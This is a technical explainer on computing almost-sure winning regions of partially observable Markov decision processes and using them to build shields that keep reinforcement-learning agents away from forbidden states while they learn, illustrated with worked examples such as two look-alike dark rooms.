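# Computing almost-sure winning regions of POMDPs for shielding learners

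## Learning under partial observation with actions that must never be taken

Shielding keeps a learning agent away from forbidden outcomes while it learns. A shield is a program that sits between the agent and its environment and, at every step, blocks the actions that might lead to such an outcome. It identifies these actions using a winning region, a set of situations from which the agent can surely avoid the forbidden outcomes and still reach its goal with probability one. Computing this region is fairly easy when the agent always sees exactly where it is, but hard when it sees only part of its situation, like a robot whose camera covers half the room. Such problems are usually modeled as partially observable Markov decision processes (POMDPs).

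### Why a penalty comes too late

In reinforcement learning, an agent picks an action and receives an observation and a numerical reward. Over many episodes it learns a policy, a rule for choosing actions, that earns as much reward as possible. At the start it doesn't know what its actions lead to, so it has to explore, often by acting at random. Carr, Junges and colleagues (2022) note in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding under Partial Observability* that an agent exploring like this will inevitably choose a harmful action. Reinforcement learning is therefore typically applied to games or to tasks that have a faithful simulator.

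An agent that receives a large negative reward for every accident learns from the penalty only after an accident has happened. In *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Könighofer, Bloem and colleagues (2025) trained a simulated delivery drone on a grid where a second drone could try to ram it. The unshielded learner, penalized for each collision, eventually learned to avoid them and earned about as much reward as a shielded learner. But it had collisions during training, while the shielded learner had none and mastered the task in a fraction of the time.

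A learner that maximises reward will also sometimes risk a penalty when the expected gain is larger. Suppose a shortcut earns 1 point and carries a 1% risk of a crash, which has a penalty of 50 points. The expected loss is half a point, so the learner takes the shortcut. Something similar happened in a second experiment by Könighofer and colleagues, in which wind could push the drone off course with a probability of 5%. The unshielded drone settled on the shortest and narrowest route past the buildings despite a relatively high risk of hitting one. A designer can raise the penalty, but Carr and colleagues warn that when one reward signal covers both safety and performance, the trade-off between them can make safety harder to learn. If unsafe actions are blocked instead, the reward doesn't have to account for safety.

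### States, observations and beliefs

A Markov decision process (MDP) is the standard model of decision-making under chance. It consists of a set of states, a set of actions, and a transition function that gives, for each state and action, the probability of every possible next state. These probabilities depend only on the current state and action. For the drone, the state is the grid cell it occupies and the actions are the four compass directions. If it heads north in a southwest wind, it reaches the cell to the north with probability p and the cell to the northeast with probability 1 − p. The agent sees the state at every step.

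A POMDP is an MDP in which the agent receives observations instead of the state, and several states may produce the same observation. Karl Johan Åström described such processes in 1965, and Kaelbling, Littman and Cassandra (1998), in *Planning and acting in partially observable stochastic domains*, brought methods from operations research to the problem of choosing good actions in them. *Revealing POMDPs* (Asadi, Chatterjee and colleagues, 2025) describes two extreme cases of the model, an ordinary MDP, in which the agent observes the state itself, and a "blind" MDP, in which it observes nothing.

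Carr and colleagues mention switching on a light, which is nearly always harmless but disastrous if there is a gas leak. We can model this as a small POMDP in which somebody comes home at night to a dark house. The house has four possible states: dark with a leak, dark without one, lit, or blown up. The two dark states look the same from the doorway.

An agent in a POMDP needs memory because one observation can stand for several states. Its policy maps the whole history of observations and actions to the next action, or to a probability distribution over actions. For example, someone who smelled gas on the stairs should act differently at the door of a dark room from someone who smelled nothing, even if the first person's nose has since adapted and both now observe the same thing. A memoryless policy, which depends only on the current observation, cannot distinguish the two cases.

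A safe policy for a POMDP can need far more memory states than the POMDP has states. *Qualitative Analysis of Partially-observable Markov Decision Processes* (Chatterjee, Doyen and Henzinger, 2009) shows this with a family of POMDPs in which chance places the agent in one of n loops whose lengths are the first n prime numbers. All positions in all loops look alike, and after each ordinary step the agent returns to the start with probability one half. At the last position of loop i, action i is fatal. A special reset action is safe only at the last position of a loop. With loops of length 2 and 3, the agent can always choose a harmless ordinary action before step 6. At step 6 it may be at the end of either loop, so both ordinary actions are risky and it has to reset. It must therefore be able to count to 6. In general, a safe policy must be able to count to the product of the n primes, even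 if it randomises. With ten loops, the POMDP has 131 states and a safe policy needs 6,469,693,230 memory states. In an MDP, memoryless strategies are enough for goals of this kind.

A belief condenses the history. It is a probability distribution over the states the agent may be in, given everything it has done and observed. After action a and observation z, Bayes' rule turns the old belief b into a new one:

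b′(s′) = O(z | s′) · Σₛ b(s) · P(s′ | s, a) / Pr(z | b, a)

Here P is the transition function, O(z | s′) is the probability of observing z in state s′, and the denominator is the overall probability of observing z, so the new values add up to one. Suppose the dark house has a gas leak on 2% of evenings, and the homecomer smells gas on 90% of those evenings and on 5% of the others. Smelling nothing then lowers the probability of a leak from 2% to 0.002 / (0.002 + 0.931), or about 0.2%.

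### Two demands in one specification

Under a reach-avoid specification, even a 0.2% risk is too high to press the switch. *Enforcing Almost-Sure Reachability in POMDPs* (Junges, Jansen and Seshia, 2020) defines such a specification by two sets of states, REACH and AVOID. A policy is winning from a belief if, starting there, it enters AVOID with probability zero and arrives in REACH with probability one. A belief is winning if some winning policy exists from it. For the house, AVOID contains the explosion and REACH contains the lit room.

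The AVOID half requires a zero probability of reaching AVOID. Any accident happens after finitely many steps, each with positive probability, so the accident has positive probability too. No possible run of events may therefore end in AVOID. A belief of 0.2% rules out the switch just as a belief of 50% would, because only the set of states with positive probability matters. This set is called the belief support.

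The AVOID half alone is too easy to satisfy, because a homecomer who sits in the dark forever never causes an explosion. The REACH half rules this out, along with actions that do no damage themselves but make the goal unattainable, such as a drone draining its battery halfway to its destination. Reaching the goal with probability one, or almost surely, is slightly weaker than reaching it in every case. For example, the homecomer might have a gas meter that is blank half the time but always right when it shows a reading. A winning policy is to keep reading the meter until it shows something, then press the switch if the house is clear, or shut the valve and air the rooms first if it is not. The meter could stay blank forever, and then the light would never go on. But the probability of n blanks in a row is (½)ⁿ, which shrinks to zero as n grows, so the policy reaches the lit room almost surely.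 There is no upper limit on how long this takes.

This requirement is too strict for some problems. A delivery drone flying among erratic aircraft may have no action that rules out a collision, in which case no winning policy exists. For such cases, Könighofer and colleagues describe shields that allow a small risk over a fixed number of steps. They also note that shields that allow no risk may be too conservative, since they treat unlikely and likely accidents alike.

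### What a shield does at each step

A shield enforces the specification by filtering the learner's actions. It uses the last action and the new observation to update the set of states the agent may be in. For each available action, it then checks whether every set of states that could come next lies in the winning region. It blocks the actions that fail this check, and the learner chooses freely among the rest. In the dark house, the set at first contains both "leak" and "no leak", so the shield blocks the light switch but allows the meter. Once the meter reads clear, only "no leak" remains and the shield allows the switch. Computing the winning region from a model of the environment takes the most work, but it is finished before learning starts. During training, the shield only updates one set and looks up a stored result.

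This procedure does not depend on how the learner works internally. *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* calls the arrangement pre-shielding. In post-shielding, the learner picks an action first and the shield replaces it if it is unsafe. Both require someone to supply at least an approximate model of when an action is unsafe. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (2017), an early paper on shielding, names this need for prior knowledge of the environment as the method's main downside. The guarantee is only as good as the model, so if the model of the house omits the gas pipe, the shield will let the homecomer press the switch.

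A shield also cannot make the learner move towards the goal. It keeps REACH attainable, but a learner that never tries the meter stays in the dark. Learners that keep giving every permitted action a nonzero probability reach the goal almost surely.

### How hard it is to decide whether a winning policy exists

A SAT solver is a program that finds values making a propositional formula true, or proves that there are none. A problem is NP-complete if a computer can check a proposed solution quickly and every other problem with that property can be translated into it. Nobody knows a method that solves such problems quickly in all cases. A problem is EXPTIME-complete if it is among the hardest problems solvable in time exponential in the size of the input. Provably, no method solves these quickly in all cases.

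Deciding whether a winning policy exists for a POMDP is EXPTIME-complete. Chatterjee and colleagues proved the lower bound for reaching a goal almost surely. For safety, the AVOID half of the objective, the lower bound follows from earlier results on games with partial observation. Both problems can be solved in polynomial time for MDPs, so the added difficulty comes entirely from partial observability.

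For POMDPs, it is undecidable whether some policy reaches the goal with probability at least 0.95, which means that no algorithm can answer correctly in every case. Even approximating the best achievable probability is impossible in general. Asadi and colleagues also list as undecidable whether there are policies whose success probability comes arbitrarily close to one, without necessarily reaching it. Requiring a probability of exactly one makes the problem tractable by comparison, because the sizes of the probabilities no longer matter. An algorithm has to examine only sets of possible states, and a finite POMDP has finitely many of them, although forty states that look alike already form about a trillion sets.

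Restricting the search to simple policies reduces the computation required. Chatterjee, Chmelík and Davies (2015), in *A Symbolic SAT-based Algorithm for Almost-sure Reachability with Small Strategies in POMDPs*, showed that finding a memoryless winning strategy is NP-complete, so the problem suits a SAT solver. They argue that a policy with a small amount of memory is enough in many practical cases, though the prime-number loops show that this isn't always true.

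A shield should allow many winning policies, from as many situations as possible, because a learner confined to a single policy has nothing left to learn. A strict shield can also lower the reward. In the windy grid, the drone whose shield forbade all risk took the longest route and earned a lower reward than the drones whose shields allowed a little risk. Building a useful shield therefore means working out which sets of possible states are winning, how a program can compute them without listing them all, and how much freedom the resulting shield leaves the learner.

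## Belief supports: what the agent can know without probabilities

The belief support, the set of states the agent may be in, changes as the agent acts and observes. At the start, it contains the possible initial states. If the current support is U and the agent takes action a and then observes z, the new support is

U′ = { s′ : s′ has observation z, and P(s′ | s, a) > 0 for some s in U }

After taking action a and observing z, the agent computes its new belief support by collecting all the states that a can lead to from the old support and dropping those that don't match z. Bayes' rule gives a positive probability to exactly the same states, so the agent can update the support without computing a belief. It has to know which transitions are possible, but not how likely they are. The possible transitions form a graph, with an arrow labelled a from s to s′ wherever P(s′ | s, a) is positive,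 and the update needs only this graph and the observations. *Compositional Shield Synthesis for Safe Reinforcement Learning in Partial Observability* (Carr, Bakirtzis and Topcu, 2025) points out that this helps in practice because the exact probabilities are often unknown.

The rule above assumes that each state has a single observation. If the sensor is noisy, the condition "s′ has observation z" becomes "s′ can produce z". The homecomer at the dark house may smell gas or smell nothing whether or not there is a leak, so the support contains both dark states either way. A modeler can also move the noise into the transitions by splitting each state into one copy per observation, such as "leak, smell" and "leak, no smell". *Optimal Cost Almost-sure Reachability in POMDPs* (Chatterjee, Chmelík and colleagues, 2014) gives this construction, which multiplies the number of states by at most the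 number of observations. From here on, every state has one observation.

### Two rooms that look alike

An agent is in one of two dark rooms, L or R, and doesn't know which. Both rooms give the observation "dark". The agent has three actions:

- "look" does nothing with probability 1/2. Otherwise a light flashes, which moves the agent from L to a state FL or from R to a state FR. Each of these has its own observation, so the agent now knows which room it is in.
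- "left" leads from L to the goal and from R to the trap.
- "right" leads from L to the trap and from R to the goal.

After a flash, any action returns the agent from FL to L or from FR to R. The goal and the trap also have their own observations, and the agent stays in either one once it gets there. REACH contains only the goal and AVOID only the trap.

States with different observations never belong to the same support, so there are seven supports:

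| Support | Observation | Winning? | How to win from it |
|---|---|---|---|
| {L, R} | dark | yes | "look" until a flash, then continue as below |
| {L} | dark | yes | "left" |
| {R} | dark | yes | "right" |
| {FL} | flash in L | yes | any action, then "left" |
| {FR} | flash in R | yes | any action, then "right" |
| {goal} | goal | yes | already there |
| {trap} | trap | no | |

Suppose the agent starts with a 70% belief that it is in L. It looks and still observes "dark". Since "look" fails equally often in both rooms, its belief stays at 70% and its support stays {L, R}. It looks again and sees the flash of FR, so the support becomes {FR}. After any next action, it observes "dark" again. Only R can follow FR, so the support is now {R}, and "right" takes the agent to the goal. If it had assumed at the start that it was in the likelier room, it would have gone left from R into the trap.

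The support can stay the same even when the evidence against one of its states is overwhelming. In a variant of the example, "look" produces a flash 90% of the time in L and 10% of the time in R, and the agent starts with even odds. Each look without a flash makes R nine times more likely relative to L. After ten such looks, the probability of L is about one in 3.5 billion, but L is still in the support. "Right" could still lead to the trap, so no winning policy can choose it here.

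### Why only the support matters

Two beliefs with the same support are either both winning or both not, and every non-empty subset of a winning support is winning. Junges and colleagues state these as two lemmas, and both follow from the same sum. Let σ be any policy and X any set of states. The probability of reaching X from belief b under σ is a weighted average over the states the agent may start in:

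Pr(reach X from b) = Σₛ b(s) · Pr(reach X from s)

The policy is the same in every term, because σ chooses actions from the observed history and cannot use the hidden starting state.

If X is AVOID, this sum must be zero for a winning policy. None of the terms is negative, so the probability of reaching AVOID must be zero from every state with b(s) > 0. If X is REACH, the sum must be one. The weights add up to one and no probability exceeds one, so the probability of reaching REACH must be one from every state in the support. σ therefore wins from b exactly when it wins from each state in b's support.

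This proves the first lemma, since the condition doesn't depend on the size of any nonzero b(s). A policy that wins from a 50–50 belief over L and R also wins from a 99–1 belief. It also proves the second, because σ already wins from every state in the subset. An agent that can rule out more states can still follow the same policy. A list of winning supports therefore needs to contain only those not contained in a larger one. In the two-room example, {L, R}, {FL}, {FR} and {goal} represent all six winning supports.

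The union of two winning supports isn't always winning. If we remove the "look" action from the example, {L} and {R} are still winning, but {L, R} isn't, because "left" wins only from L and "right" only from R. The union is winning only if a single policy wins from both supports.

The exact transition probabilities don't matter either, as long as none changes to or from zero. If "look" worked one time in a hundred, the same six supports would still be winning. But if "left" had a one-in-a-million chance of leading from L to the trap, {L}, {FL} and {L, R} would no longer be winning, because the agent would have no safe way out of L.

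### Almost surely is weaker than surely

From {L, R}, the agent can reach the goal almost surely (with probability 1) but not surely (in every possible run). "Left" and "right" both risk the trap, so the agent has to look first, and the look may fail. The looks could fail forever, but the probability of that is zero. On average the agent needs four steps, made up of two looks, one step back to the dark room and one step to the goal. From the other five winning supports, it can reach the goal surely.

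Chatterjee and colleagues' paper on small strategies illustrates the difference between sure and almost-sure reachability with a process that has one action and two states. At each step, the process moves from the start to the goal with probability 1/2 and otherwise stays put. It reaches the goal with probability one, although one possible run stays at the start forever. The same is true if the chance of staying put is 2/3 or 3/4. Sure reachability fails here because it requires every possible run to reach the goal, even if the worst outcome occurs every time. Almost-sure reachability holds because it allows runs that never arrive, as long as their total probability is zero. Research on automated planning similarly distinguishes "strong" plans, which must succeed in every run, from "strong cyclic" plans, which may keep retrying.

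Retrying works because the chance of success doesn't shrink toward zero. Transition probabilities in a finite POMDP are fixed, so the smallest positive one is a lower limit for all positive ones. If successive looks instead succeeded with probability 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on, they would all fail with probability about 29%.

The difference between "surely" and "almost surely" matters only for the REACH half of the specification. For the AVOID half, the two mean the same thing, as Chatterjee and colleagues note in the paper that introduced the prime-number loops, because any accident that can happen has a positive probability.

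In *Optimal Cost Almost-sure Reachability in POMDPs*, Chatterjee and colleagues adapt the prime-number loops to show that the average time to the goal can be very long. With loops of length 2, 3 and 5, the agent can safely try for the goal only after seeing the same observation 30 times in a row, and each step has an even chance of sending it back to the start. The model has 13 states, and even the fastest winning policy needs about three billion steps on average.

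### Why the current observation is not enough

No memoryless strategy wins from {L, R}, even a randomised one. Such a strategy must treat every "dark" observation the same way, before and after a flash. If it gives "left" any positive probability in the dark, the agent may go left on the first step while in R and fall into the trap. The same goes for "right" in L. That leaves only "look", and an agent that always looks never leaves the rooms. From {L} alone, the memoryless strategy "go left in the dark" wins.

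Junges and colleagues find the same conflict in a small maze. Its cells 6, 7 and 8 look alike because each has neighbours only to the north and south. The goal is south of cell 7, while the cells south of 6 and 8 are forbidden. An agent that may be in 6 or 8 has to go north, but when it later reaches 7, it sees the same thing and must go south. The problem also appears in larger models. Chatterjee and colleagues used a SAT solver to show that no memoryless strategy wins in their Hallway problems, in which a robot crosses a grid with traps and sees only the walls next to it.

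The support contains all the history an agent needs to win. Chatterjee and colleagues proved this in 2014 with a strategy that makes the same check as a shield at each step and picks uniformly at random among the allowed actions. This strategy wins almost surely from every winning support. In the two-room example, it always chooses "look" at {L, R}. At {L}, it chooses between "left" and "look", since a needless look does no harm. It reaches the goal from {L, R} in 5.5 steps on average, compared with four for an agent that goes straight to the exit once it knows its room. A controller with three memory states ("don't know", "in L" and "in R") is enough for this example.

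### What a sequence of supports leaves out

Supports can be misleading if we treat them as the states of an ordinary MDP. Chatterjee and colleagues give an example with four states and only one action. State 0 leads to state 1 or state 2. State 2 leads only to itself, while state 1 either stays put or moves to state 3. The agent can recognise state 3 but can't tell the other three apart. The support starts as {0} and then becomes {1, 2}. After that, it either stays {1, 2} or becomes {3}.

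A run that enters state 2 stays there forever, but the supports make it look as though the process must eventually reach state 3, since {3} can follow {1, 2} at every step. If state 3 is unsafe, an accident therefore looks certain even though there is a positive probability of avoiding it. The error is more serious if state 3 is the goal, because the agent then appears to reach it almost surely, although some runs never get there.

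The second lemma shows the mistake. The goal is unreachable from {2}, which is a subset of {1, 2}, so {1, 2} cannot be winning. In general, every state in the support, not just some, must have a path to the goal that uses only actions that are safe for the whole support. The 2014 proof by Chatterjee and colleagues handles this by tracking the true state together with the current support. A program that searches the graph of all supports needs a similar check.

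### How many supports there are

If n(z) is the number of states with observation z, the number of supports is

Σ_z (2ⁿ⁽ᶻ⁾ − 1)

because any non-empty set of states with the same observation may be a support. For the two rooms, this gives 2² − 1 = 3 supports for "dark" and one for each of the other four observations. Some definitions, including the one that Carr, Bakirtzis and Topcu use, count all non-empty subsets of states. The example then has 63 supports, but 56 of them mix observations and can never occur.

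The total depends much more on how many states look alike than on how many there are. Junges and colleagues report these sizes for some of their test problems, all of which take place on small grids:

| Problem | States | Observations | Supports |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evade, 6 × 6: reach an exit despite a faster pursuer | 4,232 | 2,202 | 1.1 × 10⁸ |
| Obstacle, 6 × 6: cross a grid with hidden traps | 37 | 4 | 1.1 × 10⁹ |
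| Obstacle, 8 × 8 | 65 | 4 | 2.9 × 10¹⁷ |
| Rocks, 6 × 6: tell valuable rocks from dangerous ones | 816 | 74 | 7.7 × 10²⁵ |

The smaller Obstacle grid has fewer than a hundredth as many states as Evade but ten times as many supports. The agent in Obstacle observes only whether it is on a trap or at the exit, so nearly all cells look the same to it. The 8 × 8 grid has almost exactly 2⁵⁸ supports, so about 58 of its 65 states must share one observation. A program checking a billion supports per second would need about nine years for this grid and more than two billion years for Rocks. Carr, Bakirtzis and Topcu use an Obstacle grid with 401 states. If 300 of these look alike, there are about 2 × 10⁹⁰ supports.

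Keeping track of the current support still takes only one bit per state, or 65 bits for the 8 × 8 grid. Many supports also never occur. In the POMDP with ten prime-number loops, 129 states look alike, so there are about 7 × 10³⁸ possible supports. But all the loops advance in step, so a safe agent only encounters supports that contain exactly one position from each loop. There are about 6.5 billion of these, one for each memory state that a safe policy needs.

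## Winning regions and the shield built from them

A winning region is a set of winning belief supports, each of which is a set of states. The maximal winning region contains every winning support. In the two-room example, it has six members: {L, R}, {L}, {R}, {FL}, {FR} and {goal}.

A shield can also use a smaller region, which is often much easier to compute, but some smaller regions are useless. The agent might get stuck at a support where every action risks leaving the region, or it might stay inside the region without ever being able to reach the goal.

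### What a usable region needs

The successors of a support under an action are the supports that the agent may have after taking that action, one for each possible observation. A set of supports is deadlock-free if every support in it has at least one action whose successors all lie in the set. A deadlock-free set is productive if, for every support in the set and every state in that support, some finite sequence of actions can lead from that state to the goal, and all successors of each action along the way lie in the set.

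Adding or removing one support in the two-room example is enough to lose each property:

| Set of supports | Winning region? | Maximal? | Deadlock-free? | Productive? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All six winning supports | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| The six without {L, R} | yes | no | yes | yes |
| The six without {goal} | yes | no | yes | no |
| The six without {FL} | yes | no | no | no |
| The six plus {trap} | no | no | yes | no |

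The set without {L, R} still works for an agent that starts knowing its room. In the set without {goal}, the agent can always look again, but "left" at {L} leads out of the set, so the agent can never finish. Without {FL}, the agent has no allowed action at {L, R}, because "look" may lead to {FL} and either exit may lead to the trap. The last set is deadlock-free only because an agent in the trap stays there, which shows that a deadlock-free set can be unsafe if it isn't a winning region.

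Every productive set is deadlock-free, because a path to the goal begins with an action that keeps the agent in the set, and an agent that has reached the goal stays there. The maximal winning region is always productive. A winning policy visits only winning supports, because any chance of entering a losing one would bring its probability of reaching the goal below one. It must also have some path to the goal from every state the agent may be in.

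Junges and colleagues' definition of "productive" requires a path of supports from each support to the goal, but not a path from each state inside it. A variant of the two rooms, worked out here, shows why the difference matters. Suppose the light flashes only in L, and a fourth action, "call", always moves the agent from L to FL or from R to FR. All six supports are still winning, because the agent can call and then take the correct exit. Now remove {FR} from the region. At {L, R}, "call" may lead to {FR}, so only "look" stays in the region. There is still a path of supports from {L, R} to {FL} to {L} to {goal}, but an agent that is in R never sees a flash and looks forever. The maximal region doesn't have this problem, and neither do the regions that Junges and colleagues compute, since their search requires a path to the goal from every state.

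### Combining policies and merging supports

The definition of a winning region doesn't specify which policy wins from which support, because this isn't necessary. If one policy wins from support U and another wins from support V, a third policy can win from both by following the first when the agent starts at U and the second when it starts at V. The agent can do this because it knows its own support.

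The combined policy has to follow the policy it chooses until the end. Suppose the policy for {L} is "look once, then go left", and the policy for {FL} is "do anything, then go left". Both policies win, but an agent that chooses again at every step, always taking the first action of the policy for its current support, looks whenever its support is {L} and never goes left.

Merging two winning supports, however, can produce a support that isn't winning, as the example without "look" showed. In the region {{L}, {R}}, the agent knows which room it is in, but with the support {L, R} it doesn't, so it has no basis for choosing an exit. This problem can't arise in an ordinary MDP, where every support has a single state.

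To store a region, Junges and colleagues keep only the largest winning supports for each observation. With "look" available, the entry for "dark" is the single set {L, R}. Without it, the entry is two sets, {L} and {R}. In the worst case, n states that look alike can have as many largest sets as there are ways to choose half of the states, which is about 3 × 10¹⁶ for 58 states.

### The shield

Junges and colleagues define a shield as a function ν that assigns a set of allowed actions to each support. For a region W and every support U in it, the shield must satisfy

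ν(U) ⊆ { a : every successor of U under a lies in W }

An action is allowed only if no observation that may follow it takes the agent out of the region. The largest shield for W allows every action that passes this test. For the maximal region of the two-room example, it looks like this:

| Support | Allowed actions | Why the others are blocked |
|---|---|---|
| {L, R} | look | "left" and "right" may both lead to {trap} |
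| {L} | look, left | "right" leads to {trap} |
| {R} | look, right | "left" leads to {trap} |
| {FL} | look, left, right | |
| {FR} | look, left, right | |
| {goal} | look, left, right | |

The support {trap} is outside the region, so the shield has no entry for it. The shield blocks four of the 18 support-action pairs.

If the winning region includes all non-empty subsets of its members, an agent never loses an allowed action by learning more about its state. For example, at {L, R} it may only look, but once it knows that it is in L, it may look or go left. For any action, each successor of a smaller support is contained in a successor of the larger one, so if the larger successors are in the region, the smaller ones are too.

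The largest shield for the maximal region blocks only actions that no winning policy takes, as Chatterjee and colleagues prove in their paper on optimal costs. A policy that took a blocked action with positive probability might reach a losing support, from which it could not reach the goal with probability one. They also show that every winning support has at least one allowed action. A learner behind this shield can therefore still find any winning policy, including the one with the highest reward.

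A shield built from a smaller region blocks more actions. If W contains only {L} and {goal}, the shield forbids "look" at {L}, because the light may flash and {FL} is not in W, so "left" is the only option. The shield also allows no actions for an agent that starts at a support outside W, so the initial support must be in W.

A winning region excludes situations in which a crash is still several steps away but can no longer be avoided, such as a car approaching a wall too fast to stop. A shield built from the region therefore has to look only one step ahead. Checking only whether the next step may be an accident would be a weaker rule, because it would let the car get into such a situation.

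One list of allowed actions per support is enough because the specification permits no risk. If it instead permitted a 10% chance of an accident, an agent that came across two shortcuts, each with an 8% risk, could take either one but not both, because the combined risk would be about 15%. Whether the second shortcut was acceptable would then depend on whether the agent had already taken the first. Junges and colleagues note that, even in MDPs, a maximal winning region exists for almost-sure goals but not for goals with a probability threshold.

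### The loop at run time

The agent starts with the support U that contains all possible initial states. At each step, the following happens:

1. For each action, the program finds all states to which the action can lead from U and groups them by observation. Each group is one successor support.
2. For each successor support, it looks up the stored sets for that observation and checks whether one of them contains the support. If any successor support fails this check, it blocks the action.
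3. The learner chooses among the remaining actions.
4. The environment returns an observation z. The new U is the group that belongs to z under the chosen action.

A program can store each support as a string of bits, with one bit for each state that has the support's observation. A stored set contains a support if its string has a 1 everywhere the support's string does. For example, the two bits for the observation "dark" could stand for states L and R. If "look" is available, the stored string is 11, which contains 11, 10 and 01. Without "look", the stored strings are 10 and 01, and neither contains 11.

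Here is one possible run, in which the learner knows nothing and picks allowed actions at random:

| Step | Observation | Support | Allowed actions | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | dark | {L, R} | look | look |
| 2 | dark | {L, R} | look | look |
| 3 | flash in R | {FR} | look, left, right | left |
| 4 | dark | {R} | look, right | look |
| 5 | dark | {R} | look, right | right |
| 6 | goal | {goal} | look, left, right | |

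In step 3, "left" is harmless. In step 4, the same action would be fatal, and the shield blocks it.

Carr and colleagues (2022) illustrate the loop with a run of the pursuit problem Evade. At time 9, the shield blocked the move south and the agent went east. At time 25, the shield blocked both south and east, and the agent scanned the grid, which shrinks the support by revealing where the pursuer is.

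### Avoid-only rules: obeying the shield is enough

A policy is admissible for a shield if, after every possible history, it gives positive probability only to actions that the shield allows at the current support. The policy may use any kind of memory. For example, it can be a recurrent neural network. It doesn't have to compute supports, because the program in the loop does so.

If the specification consists only of an AVOID set, every admissible policy is safe. The agent starts at a support in the winning region, and every allowed action keeps it in the region. No support in the region contains an AVOID state, because such a support would not be winning. The agent's true state always belongs to its current support, so it is never an AVOID state.

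The argument doesn't depend on how the learner chooses among the allowed actions, so it covers every policy the learner uses during training, as long as the model includes every transition that can really happen.

For such rules the region only has to be deadlock-free, as Junges and colleagues point out. In the two-room example, the region without {goal} would be enough, although its shield keeps the agent looking in the dark forever. The region that lacks {FL} is not deadlock-free, because its shield would block all three actions at {L, R}.

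The maximal winning region can be larger for an avoid-only specification than for a reach-avoid one. Suppose a "wait" action that does nothing replaces "look". An agent at {L, R} can stay safe forever by waiting, so {L, R} is winning if the agent only has to avoid the trap. But the agent can never find out where it is, so {L, R} is losing if it also has to reach the goal.

### Reach-avoid rules: the policy must also be fair

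Under a reach-avoid specification, an admissible policy still never enters AVOID, but it may never reach the goal. At {L}, for example, the shield lets the agent look forever.

To exclude this, Junges and colleagues require the policy to be fair, meaning that it takes every action infinitely often at every support that a run visits infinitely often. "Every action" must mean every allowed action here, since an admissible policy never takes the others. They prove that any fair and admissible policy satisfies the reach-avoid specification from every winning support.

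The proof sketch treats the agent and its policy together as a Markov chain, a random process with no choices. With probability one, a finite Markov chain eventually enters a group of states that it never leaves, and it visits every state in the group again and again. Because the region is productive, a path leads from any support in such a group to the goal. The path cannot leave the group, so the group must contain the goal.

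The theorem has two gaps. Both counterexamples below are worked out here, and both are small enough to check by hand.

A shield can keep the agent in the winning region and still prevent it from reaching the goal. The definition of a shield uses ⊆, so a shield may block actions that would have kept the agent in the region. In the two-room example, a shield could allow only "look" at {L, R}, {L} and {R}, and every action at the other three supports. This shield meets the definition because looking never takes the agent out of the region. An agent that obeys it looks every time it is in the dark and never reaches the goal, even though the agent is fair, since it takes the only allowed action infinitely often.

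The proof fails because the path to the goal uses "left" at {L}, which the region permits but the shield blocks. A shield that blocked every action everywhere would also meet the definition. The simplest remedy is to use the largest shield, which allows every action that keeps the support in the region. A designer who wants to block more actions has to check that a path of allowed actions still leads to the goal from every state of every support.

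**A fair policy that fails half the time.** Two states, X1 and X2, look the same to the agent, which can take action a or c in either. In X1, action a leads to the goal with probability 1/2 and otherwise to X2. In X2, action c leads to the goal with probability 1/2 and otherwise to X1. Taking c in X1 or a in X2 only moves the agent to the other state. There is no trap, so the largest shield allows both actions everywhere.

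The agent starts with an even belief over X1 and X2 and alternates between c and a, beginning with c. If it starts in X2, c is the right action. If c fails, the agent is in X1, where a is right. Each action has an even chance of reaching the goal, so the agent reaches it almost surely. If it starts in X1, c is wrong and moves it to X2, where a is wrong and moves it back to X1, so it never reaches the goal. The agent therefore reaches the goal with probability 1/2.

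The agent's support is {X1, X2} until it reaches the goal, and it takes both actions there infinitely often. The policy is admissible and fair, but it doesn't win. As in the earlier four-state example, the supports alone don't show the failure. The true state and the policy's memory together form a closed loop that excludes the goal, and the proof sketch accounts for neither.

Fairness isn't necessary for winning either. An agent that always plays a is unfair because it never tries c, but it still reaches the goal almost surely from both states, since it is in X1 at least every second step.

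In a 2025 paper on splitting shields into parts, Carr and colleagues use a stricter definition that needs no fairness condition. They call a set of allowed actions a shield only if every admissible policy wins. This leaves the agent with fewer choices. In the two rooms, such a shield has to block "look" at {L} and {R}, since the agent could otherwise look forever. The agent's only remaining choices are at the flashes and at the goal, where they make no difference. With X1 and X2, the shield has to block either a or c. Carr and colleagues also state that a shield cannot force an agent to visit the goal. That is true under the looser definition, but a shield that meets the stricter one does force the agent to visit the goal.

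### A minimum probability for every allowed action

The second gap closes if the policy gives every allowed action at least some fixed probability ε > 0 at every step, regardless of history. The uniformly random strategy in the 2014 proof by Chatterjee and colleagues is a special case, and their pairs of true state and support can also be used to argue the general case.

Let N be the number of pairs made up of a support in the region and a state in it, and let p be the smallest positive transition probability. From every pair, a path of at most N allowed actions leads to the goal. At each step along this path, the policy picks the required action with probability at least ε, and the environment makes the required transition with probability at least p. The agent therefore has a chance of at least

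q = (ε · p)ᴺ

of reaching the goal within the next N steps, no matter where it is or what it has done. The probability that it still hasn't arrived after k · N steps is at most (1 − q)ᵏ, which shrinks to zero as k grows.

With X1 and X2, a single step is enough, because one of the two actions is always the right one. An agent that gives each action a probability of at least 5% has at least a 2.5% chance of success per step, so it needs at most 40 steps on average, and four if it chooses evenly.

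In larger models, q can be so small that the guarantee has little practical value. Carr and colleagues mention in the 2022 study that a shield can also enforce a deadline. The agent can then win from fewer situations.

The same study describes a policy as fair if it takes every allowed action with positive probability. This is correct for a policy with finitely many memory states, because it uses only finitely many probabilities and one of them is the smallest. It can be wrong if the probabilities keep shrinking. Suppose the goal is two steps away at the end of a corridor, and the agent has to choose "forward" twice in a row because "back" returns it to the start. At step k it chooses "forward" with probability 1/k, so it does so at both step k and step k + 1 with probability 1/(k(k + 1)). From step 100 onwards, these probabilities add up to 1%. An agent that is still at the start at step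 100 therefore has at least a 99% chance of never reaching the goal, although "forward" always has a positive probability.

### Which learners keep such a minimum

In 2022, Carr and colleagues trained five common learning algorithms with shields. The algorithms choose actions in different ways, so some keep a minimum probability for each action and others don't.

Deep Q-networks (DQN) and their variant double DQN estimate how much reward each action will eventually bring. During training they usually take the action with the highest estimate, but with a small probability they pick one at random. If this probability is 5% and the random choice is among three allowed actions, each action has a probability of at least about 1.7%. This minimum disappears if the designer reduces the random choices to zero, as designers often do after training. The agent then always takes the action with the highest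 estimate, and if that action is "look" at {L}, it looks forever. It remains safe, but it is no longer guaranteed to reach the goal.

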